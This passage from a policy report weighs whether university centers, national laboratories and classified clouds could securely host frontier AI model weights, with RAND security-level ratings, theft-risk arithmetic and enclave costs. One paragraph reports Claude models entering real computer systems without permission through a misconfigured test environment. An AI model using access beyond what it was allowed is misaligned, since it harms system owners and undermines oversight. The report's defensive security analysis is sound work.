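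| Requirement | University center | Open-science laboratory | Secure research partition | Weapons laboratory, classified side | Classified cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet isolation | Unmet: login nodes face the internet | Unmet: most machines are online | Partly met: no internet, but a tunnel to another site | Met: air gap | Partly met: no internet, but links to many sites |
| Outbound limit | Unmet: network built for fast transfers | Unmet: network built for fast transfers | Partly met: staff check results, but no hardware cap | Partly met: reviewers release files, but no known cap | Unmet: Impact Level 6 (IL6) rules set no cap |
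| Approved code only | Unmet: users run their own programs | Unmet: users run their own programs | Unknown: rules approve people and projects | Unknown: no public rule | Partly met: a military office approves each application |
| Staff vetting | Partly met: usually one commercial check | Partly met: federal badge check | Partly met: accredited researchers, but ordinary host staff | Met: federal clearances | Partly met: at least Secret, a lighter check than a Q clearance |
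| Two-person control | Unmet: one administrator can usually read every file | Unmet: one administrator can usually read every file | Unknown: the host can technically look inside | Unknown: no public rule on copying weights | Unknown: no public rule on copying weights |
| Building standard | Partly met: controlled entry, but no SCIF | Partly met: badges, but no SCIF for open machines | Partly met: same building as the host | Partly met: secure enough for classified work; shielded racks unknown | Partly met: approved buildings, with SCIFs at top secret |
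| Hardware supply chain | Unknown: many universities needn't follow federal rules | Partly met: federal supplier checks | Unknown: depends on the host's machine | Partly met: access to vetted suppliers, but commercial AI chips | Partly met: dedicated hardware, but probably commercial AI chips |
| Round-the-clock monitoring | Partly met: software watches the network, but Fugaku's intruder had two days | Partly met: audited logs, with less detail on storage | Unknown: host and tenant share the work | Unknown: staffing isn't public | Unknown: staffing isn't public |
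| Hostile testing | Unknown: not in the federal baseline | Unknown: not in the federal baseline | Unknown: published scores measure compliance | Unknown: officials haven't named the systems Mythos tested | Unknown: officials haven't named the systems Mythos tested |
| **Likely level** | **SL1 to SL2** | **About SL2** | **SL2 to SL3** | **SL3 to SL4** | **SL3 to SL4** |

It is unknown whether the partition meets five of the nine requirements and whether the weapons laboratory meets four of them, so those estimates could easily be wrong by a level. No host reaches SL5, because commercial AI chips still lack some of the protections that level requires.

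### The gap that limits each host

A host's level is that of its weakest necessary control, not an average of the nine.

The controls a host needs depend on what it has to protect. Thiergart and colleagues would let an operator apply fewer of the SCIF rules if it wants to prevent only the theft of weights and encryption keys, and not also sabotage and the theft of research secrets. A host that only runs finished models could probably use the shorter list. Missing radio shielding would then matter much less than unrestricted file copying.

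University centers fall short of SL3 mainly because users can read files directly and send out as much data as they like. RAND rules out both at SL3, so even an excellent security team couldn't bring the ordinary service up to that level. The Fugaku break-in, possibly the work of one skilled person, suggests that at least one leading center was at SL2 or below in November 2026. A center with good two-factor sign-in and separate management networks could plausibly reach SL2.

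An open-science laboratory has the same gap. Its federal audits and staff checks probably make it harder to enter than most universities, but its fast network is just as useful to a thief who has stolen a user's account.

A partition like FRIDGE closes much of that gap, but the host supercomputer's administrators can still technically look inside it, and SL3 should stop insiders. The partition could reasonably be rated SL3 if it had its own storage and administrators and a hard limit on outgoing data.

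The main risk at a weapons laboratory is that a cleared employee could carry the weights out. Wen Ho Lee copied files to tape at Los Alamos while holding a Q clearance, and Joshua Schulte took the CIA's hacking tools from an isolated network. If one person can still copy weights to a removable drive, the laboratory fails even the SL3 test against insiders, despite its air gap. The estimate of SL3 to SL4 assumes that the laboratories have prevented such copying since the 1990s. That seems likely, but a developer would want to see the rule against it and watch someone try to get around that rule.

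The classified cloud's main weakness is its control plane, which could let an intruder copy the disk that holds the weights. The network's many sites also give an intruder more places to start. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete SL5 standard on top of IL6, so they evidently regard IL6 as a good foundation that still lacks much of what SL5 needs.

### How secure the developers are

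A developer choosing a host would compare the host's security with its own. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. According to Faisal (2026), two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. EconoTimes (2026) gives the same rating, while Mehta (2026) puts both below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report.

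Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies' spending on security did not match their warnings about AI risk.

Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems. That is a fair reason to treat the ratings as approximate, but it doesn't show that they are too low. Outside reviewers can miss weaknesses, such as an administrator's shared password, as well as secret defenses. The estimates for the five kinds of host have the same limitation.

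Other estimates are close to these ratings. *Closing the AI Security Gap* places frontier companies broadly at SL3. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, that a few might have begun some SL4 work, and that some were much further behind. People in this small field talk to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent audits would be.

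Anthropic's own documents are more informative, because the company knows its systems and has little reason to understate its security. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it designed its protections to stop most attackers outside governments, such as criminals and corporate spies. It excluded state programs that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". The August report again excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel zero-day attacks, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop them.

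The exclusion of insiders is broader than it sounds, because Anthropic's February report defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. That would include an engineer with a grudge and no training in espionage. RAND expects an SL3 system to stop such insiders, so Anthropic's description fits a rating just below SL3 better than SL3 itself.

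Even so, Anthropic has several controls that most research centers lack. It limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, and allows only approved software on employees' devices. Staff with powerful cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour, while supercomputing centers often don't require this of ordinary users. It's hard to tell how thoroughly Anthropic applies these controls, because the public version of the August report blacks out caveats on six of the ten it lists.

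Both companies are also recruiting people from American intelligence agencies to improve their defenses against states (Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Anthropic has had less success with isolation, according to updates to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. In May 2026 it doubted that it could feasibly isolate its networks within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much an air gap would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon. The prototypes lacked matching physical security. Los Alamos already keeps a model behind an air gap, so a weapons laboratory is probably ahead on isolation of the company that would supply the weights.

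Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security of roughly SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in designing biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic says it can't commit to following this recommendation alone. An ordinary university center hosting such models would be at least two levels short of this standard.

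### What a second copy adds

A developer that lends its weights to a host normally keeps its own copy, so a thief then has two places to steal from. Let *d* be the chance that an attacker steals the weights from the developer while they are valuable, and *h* the chance that the attacker steals them from the host. If the two attempts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is:

1 − (1 − *d*) × (1 − *h*)

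Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the table uses invented ones to show how the answer depends on the attacker. In the table, a leading state has a 50 percent chance of stealing the weights from the developer, 70 percent from the university center, and 20 percent from the weapons laboratory. A criminal group has a 2 percent chance against the developer, 30 percent against the university center, and 0.1 percent against the weapons laboratory.

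| Where the weights are | Chance a state steals them | Chance a criminal group steals them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 50% | 2% |
| Developer and an equally secure host | 75% | 4% |
| Developer and a university center | 85% | 31% |
| Developer and a weapons laboratory | 60% | 2.1% |

A host as secure as the developer still adds risk because the attacker has a second copy to target. Even a perfectly secure host couldn't lower the total risk of theft, since the developer's copy remains as easy to steal as before. Spending heavily to protect the host against a leading state therefore brings limited benefit while the developer is at SL3.

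This is a poor argument for accepting a weak host. In the example, using the university center less than doubles the state's chance of stealing the weights, but it makes theft by criminals about 16 times as likely. A developer at SL3 has already made its weights hard for criminals to reach, and a copy at SL2 would remove much of that protection. A host should be at least as secure as the developer against every class of attacker the developer can already stop.

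The formula assumes that the attacker tries both sites. An attacker with the resources for only one operation would choose the weaker site, so the total chance of success would be the chance there. An equally secure host would then add no risk, while the university center would raise the state's chance from 50 to 70 percent. But a leading cyber power easily has the resources to attack both.

The attempts may also depend on each other. If both sites use the same flawed chip, an attack that fails at one will probably fail at the other, so the second copy adds less risk than the formula gives. But an intruder at the host might also find passwords or technical details that help with an attack on the developer, and the weights have to be transferred between the two sites, where they could be intercepted.

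A large developer's weights are usually at more than one site before a host receives a copy. In February 2026, Anthropic offered its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own, so several organizations' data centers probably already held the weights. If five sites each had an independent 10 percent chance of losing them, the total risk would be 41 percent, and a sixth equally secure site would raise it to 47 percent. That increase is smaller than the increase from adding a second site to the first (10 to 19 percent), but only because the existing risk is already high. According to the commentary on its August report, Anthropic lists the uneven security of its computing providers among the reasons that protecting weights is getting harder.

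*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered real computer systems without permission. The models could reach the internet because an outside evaluator had misconfigured its test environment. No weights are known to have been lost through an outside organization's mistake, but a similar misconfiguration in a weight enclave could let stolen data out.

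The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports another case, in which contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password for programs. The key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The contractors could use the models but not copy them. If attackers could reach a host's copy of the weights, a response after two weeks would almost certainly be too late.

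A developer can limit the loss from a theft by giving the host a less capable model. In February 2026, Anthropic's best model was Claude Opus 4.6, but the strongest version of Claude Gov, which it supplies to Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds, was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A thief who got into those clouds would have stolen a less valuable model than the best one on Anthropic's own servers.

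## What an upgrade costs and how long it takes

A university center that wants to host frontier weights could tighten security across its whole shared system, build a small isolated enclave, or rent space in an existing classified facility.

| Project | Level it could plausibly reach | Largest cost | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harden the whole shared center | SL2, or SL3 if users give up free sessions and fast transfers | Lost time for every user | The center's ordinary work depends on what SL3 forbids |
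| Build a small enclave | SL3, perhaps SL4 with government help | Security staff | Experienced people and suitable chips are scarce |
| Rent classified space | That of the facility, probably SL3 to SL4 | Rent and clearances | Renters need a government sponsor and enough power for AI chips |

Two-factor sign-in, separate management networks and faster software updates are worth having even at a center with no frontier weights. The main burden of stricter security would be lost time for the center's users. Suppose a center has 2,000 users who each spend a quarter of their working hours on the machine and lose a tenth of those hours to SL3 rules. Together they would lose 50 working years annually, worth $10 million if a researcher costs $200,000 a year. An enclave would spare most users this loss.

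Renting classified office space looks cheap. Nooks, a company that runs shared classified offices, charges $500 per user per month, according to RADICL's *Nooks' Sean Blackman on Classified Infrastructure as a Service*. At that rate, desks for 50 researchers would cost $300,000 a year. The Pentagon also plans a network of mobile SCIFs, though the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says it is unclear whether companies will have to pay to use them.

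But these rooms are meant for cleared people on government contracts. According to Area Development's *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025), few companies rent them out, and some agencies don't let contractors use rented ones. The rooms are also unlikely to have the half megawatt of power that a few hundred AI chips need. A classified cloud or a weapons laboratory has enough power, but most outside researchers could not get access.

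### What secure rooms cost

Area Development puts the average cost of a SCIF between $350 and $1,000 a square foot. Two recent university buildings for defense research fall within that range. The University of Maryland's 110,000-square-foot intelligence and security laboratory will cost $65 million, or about $590 a square foot, according to Maryland Today (2026). Auburn University spent more than $30 million on a 50,000-square-foot building in Huntsville, Alabama, or more than $600 a square foot (256 Today's *From concept to capability*). Both figures average over whole buildings, which probably include ordinary offices and workshops, so a fully protected room would cost more.

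The first phase of a 57,727-square-foot Nooks site cost $9.1 million, according to Bryan Construction's *Nooks*. That is only $158 a square foot if the phase covered the whole site, but it may have covered less.

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) is a better guide for a small enclave. It starts with the price of an ordinary office and adds multiples of that price for size, risk and radio shielding. For an unshielded US facility of up to 5,000 square feet at the lowest risk rating, construction and security labor each add the price of the office, bringing the total to three times that price. Shielding and the highest risk rating raise the total to 4.2 times. The security labor includes watching the builders, since a foreign intelligence service could bribe one of them to hide a device in a wall.

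The Texas Higher Education Coordinating Board's *Average Construction Costs FY 2019-2025* (2026) lists two averages for university offices, $302 and $666 a square foot. Multiplying the lower by three and the higher by 4.2 gives a range of $906 to about $2,800 a square foot. The Army guidance behind these multiples expired in 2014 and was meant only for early budgets. The government has since tightened its SCIF standard, so the real multiples may be higher.

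### An estimate for 256 accelerators

An enclave with 256 accelerators (AI chips) could run a one-terabyte model for many researchers at once and fine-tune it on a modest scale. The low case below is designed for SL3 and uses unshielded rooms in a center with spare power and cooling. The high case is designed for SL4 and adds shielded rooms and racks from the draft SL5 standard, but neither case would reach SL5.

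| Building cost | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Secure rooms | 4,000 square feet at $906: $3.6 million | 5,000 square feet at $2,800: $14.0 million |
| Power and cooling for half a megawatt | Connection to spare capacity: $1.0 million | New capacity at $10.7 million a megawatt: $5.4 million |
| Shielded racks | None | 16 at $150,000: $2.4 million |
| Output cap, one-way links, alarms and cameras | $1.0 million | $4.0 million |
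| Design and security tests before opening | $1.0 million | $4.0 million |
| **Total** | **$6.6 million** | **$29.8 million** |

The price of new power and cooling is a 2025 world average for data center construction from the consultancy Turner & Townsend, cited in *AI Data Centers* (Amara, 2026). The prices in the last three rows are assumptions. Racks that meet the draft's shielding requirement are specialized, so a real quotation could differ greatly from $150,000.

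| Yearly cost | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, day and night | One post at $50 an hour: $0.4 million | Three posts at $100 an hour: $2.6 million |
| Custodians | 12 at $250,000: $3.0 million | 22 at $400,000: $8.8 million |
| Security team | 24 at $200,000: $4.8 million | 100 at $300,000: $30.0 million |
| Reviewers of researchers' code | 4 at $250,000: $1.0 million | 8 at $400,000: $3.2 million |
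| Hired attackers to test the defenses | $0.5 million | $3.0 million |
| Electricity | $80 a megawatt-hour: $0.4 million | $120 a megawatt-hour: $0.5 million |
| **Total** | **$10.1 million** | **$48.1 million** |

The security team sizes are RAND's figures for SL3 and SL4. The high case adds ten custodians to escort visitors and requires two people to review each program. Pay includes benefits and overhead, and all the rates are assumptions. The totals exclude the accelerators, repairs and the scientists' own salaries.

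Staffing the enclave would cost far more than building it. Even in the high case, eight months of operation would cost more than construction. The security team is the largest expense in both cases and the easiest to share. If a national laboratory already had a suitable team of 100 and charged the enclave for a quarter of it, the annual cost in the high case would fall to $25.6 million. The host would then have to trust a larger organization's staff, some of whom might be able to access the weights.

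The chips would cost $10 million to $18 million, assuming $40,000 to $70,000 per accelerator, including its share of the server and network. Protecting them for five years would cost $57 million in the low case and $270 million in the high case, roughly 6 to 15 times the price of the chips. An enclave with ten times as many chips would need more power and space but hardly any more guards or security engineers. One or two large enclaves for the whole country would therefore make better use of the money than a small one at each university, though a site holding several developers' weights would also be a more attractive target.

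### How this compares with existing budgets

NSF paid $10 million for Anvil, a supercomputer at Purdue University, and $60 million for Frontera, a much larger one in Texas. Even the low case would cost about as much each year as NSF paid for Anvil, and more than the $7 million a year that NSF gives NAIRR's operations center.

Energy Department laboratories have more money for security. In fiscal year 2024 the department had about $190 million for security at its ten main open-science laboratories, an average of $19 million each. The low case would increase one laboratory's share by about half. Physical security for the nuclear weapons complex cost roughly $1 billion that year. Much of that pays for guarding plutonium, uranium and warheads, so the total is a poor guide to what a computer room needs. But a weapons laboratory could protect an enclave with guards and fences it already pays for.

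American universities that work for the Pentagon face related costs under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Defense Department's security rules for contractors. RAND's SL3 requirements include the measures in Level 3, CMMC's highest level. The Defense Department estimated in 2024 that moving up to Level 3 would cost a small organization $2.7 million initially and $490,000 a year afterwards, and a larger one $21.1 million and $4.1 million. The low case's building cost falls between the two initial figures. Its yearly cost is higher than both yearly figures, mainly because an enclave needs its own custodians and a security team of the size RAND specifies. A university that already meets the Pentagon's rules would have paid for some of this work.

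### Lost research time

Security also takes up researchers' time, which doesn't appear in a construction budget. Suppose 50 researchers who each cost $200,000 a year lose 30 percent of their time to travel, escorts and waiting for code reviews. The lost time is worth $3 million a year, nearly a third of the low case's running cost. If the accelerators last five years and sit idle half the time while researchers wait, the host wastes another $1 million to $1.8 million a year.

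RAND's experts disagreed widely about how much such disruption costs and how much security it adds. Thiergart argued in 2025 that dividing information among small groups, as intelligence agencies do, would be too costly for AI companies, which have to keep innovating. A research host is under less pressure because it isn't racing to release a product. Many of its researchers would otherwise have no access to the weights, so even slow access would be a gain. Delay would be a much bigger problem for an evaluator who has to finish before a model's release.

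### What more money can't hurry

Auburn finished its building in 11 months. Maryland broke ground in April 2026 and expects only the shell by the second quarter of 2027. Area Development reported in early 2025 that accreditation, the government's approval of a SCIF, typically took 12 to 18 months and could take twice as long under the new standard. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) puts the time from construction to accreditation at up to several years. CSCI promises an accredited facility in six to eight months in *Secure Facilities as a Service (SFaaS)*, but it sells these facilities, so its best case is a poor basis for a host's schedule.

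A university might not be able to apply for accreditation. Defense Department rules described by NAVFAC (2022), the Navy's construction command, first require an official to certify that the work needs a SCIF and that no existing SCIF could serve. Studying a company's unclassified model would probably not qualify. The university could instead build the rooms to the SCIF standard and approve them itself, as the draft SL5 standard allows, though with less assurance.

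In an earlier note, Holland & Knight (2025) warned that facilities that don't meet the revised standard also risk losing their accreditation. Area Development expects some will have to strip rooms to the bare shell to improve radio protection. An enclave's budget should therefore include a reserve for rebuilding.

Clearances take months and need a government sponsor. A host that starts the process before construction can build while it waits, but offering higher salaries won't speed up the investigations. The need for experienced people is another limit, since RAND wants at least ten members of an SL4 security team to have dealt with state attackers.

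The chips have the longest lead time. Thiergart and colleagues explain that engineers must build security features into a chip before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. Developing those features takes years, and a customer can't influence the design after tapeout. A buyer of 256 accelerators has almost no influence even before then. The largest AI companies and the government could ask for better protection, and a research host would then benefit by waiting for the next generation of chips.

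A center that started in January 2027 could plausibly open the low-case enclave in the second half of 2028, after six months of design, a year of construction and several months of testing. The high case might take until 2029 or 2030. By then developers will have replaced today's best models several times. A center therefore shouldn't build an enclave for one model, and it would need a developer's commitment to supply new models.

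### The SL5 timetable and a national sprint

RAND generally advises organizations to put one security level fully in place before starting on the next, because cost and effort rise steeply. But it advises those that must climb several levels within a few years to begin the slow SL4 and SL5 measures, some of which may take years, while they are still completing the lower levels.

The SL5 Task Force takes the same approach. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Companies would prepare the buildings, chips and organization in advance, and would adopt the most disruptive working rules only when they judged a model dangerous or valuable enough to justify them.

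Preparing early without accepting the full loss of productivity is sensible for developers but suits a research host less well. A developer can keep working in its ordinary data centers until the danger grows, but a host needs its protections working on the day it receives frontier weights, because the weights could be stolen during the six months it takes to switch them on. Thiergart also left open whether companies could still run models for users at SL5. If they couldn't, a facility at that level could store the weights safely but would be of little use to researchers.

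Nevo proposes a national sprint of two to three years, coordinated by the White House, to develop the chips, software, staff screening and buildings that SL5 requires. For the buildings, the government would proceed in three steps:

1. The Defense and Energy Departments and a federal AI standards center would study whether a highly secure AI data center is feasible, including whether existing government or commercial sites could be converted.
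2. One of the two departments would fund small pilot facilities that can run models but not train large ones from scratch. These would test the technology and train staff, and could take in a model on short notice if it proved dangerous after training.
3. The government would build full-scale SL5 data centers with private partners, for tens of billions of dollars. It would own them, and contractors would run them much as they run the national laboratories.

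The NSA, Cyber Command and CIA would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them, using unknown software flaws, break-ins and insiders' passwords. Few universities could buy tests of that quality.

The second step is the most relevant to outside research because a pilot that runs finished models is close to what most evaluators and interpretability researchers need. The high-case enclave gives a rough idea of the pilot's price. But Nevo designed the pilots for testing security and for government customers, and would limit physical access to the full-scale sites to vetted people needed to run them. Outside researchers would get access only if the government planned for them from the beginning, since adding a visitors' room to a finished SL5 building would mean changing its walls, staffing and rules.

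### Who might pay

| Payer | Reason to pay | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | It bears most of the loss from a theft | It could threaten to withdraw the money if it disliked the research |
| A science agency | Independent research on AI benefits the public | Even the low case would use up much of its money for AI computing |
| A defense or energy agency | It already has guards, cleared staff and a national security mission | It may want secrecy or a say in what researchers study |
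| The researchers' institutions | Their scientists use the enclave | Fifty users would have to pay about $200,000 each a year in the low case |

A joint fund could ease the first difficulty. If several developers paid into it in advance and an independent body chose the research projects, no single company could end an unwelcome study by withdrawing its money. Government could contribute the expensive parts it already has, such as guards and clearance investigations.

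The strongest objection is that the money would protect the weights better if it were spent at the developers, which already hold the same weights as well as newer models. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* describes models that companies use internally or are still testing as particularly valuable targets. A host would have only the models that developers lent it, and securing those copies would not protect the developers' own.

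This objection would be decisive if preventing theft were the only aim. But supporters of a host can reply that they are paying for independent research, which better security at the developer wouldn't provide. They can also doubt that a lack of money is the main limit on developers' security. Nevo argues that companies underinvest because they would suffer only a fraction of the harm from a theft or sabotage, and because a company that spends heavily on security when its competitors don't may fall behind them. A public grant wouldn't remove the risk of falling behind, since strict security often hurts a company mainly by slowing its work. Thiergart suggests rewards that might, such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules for companies that reach a high security level.

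A research enclave could also test measures that developers hesitate to impose on their own engineers. If 50 scientists could do good interpretability work behind a hardware output cap, developers would find it harder to argue that such a cap is impractical.

A cheaper alternative would be to build the research rooms at the developer's secure site and let an outside body decide who works there. This would avoid making a second copy of the weights, and the rooms could use the developer's guards and security team. The developer would still control the building and the machines, so the outside body would need a contract that stopped the developer from turning researchers away or withdrawing a model halfway through a study.
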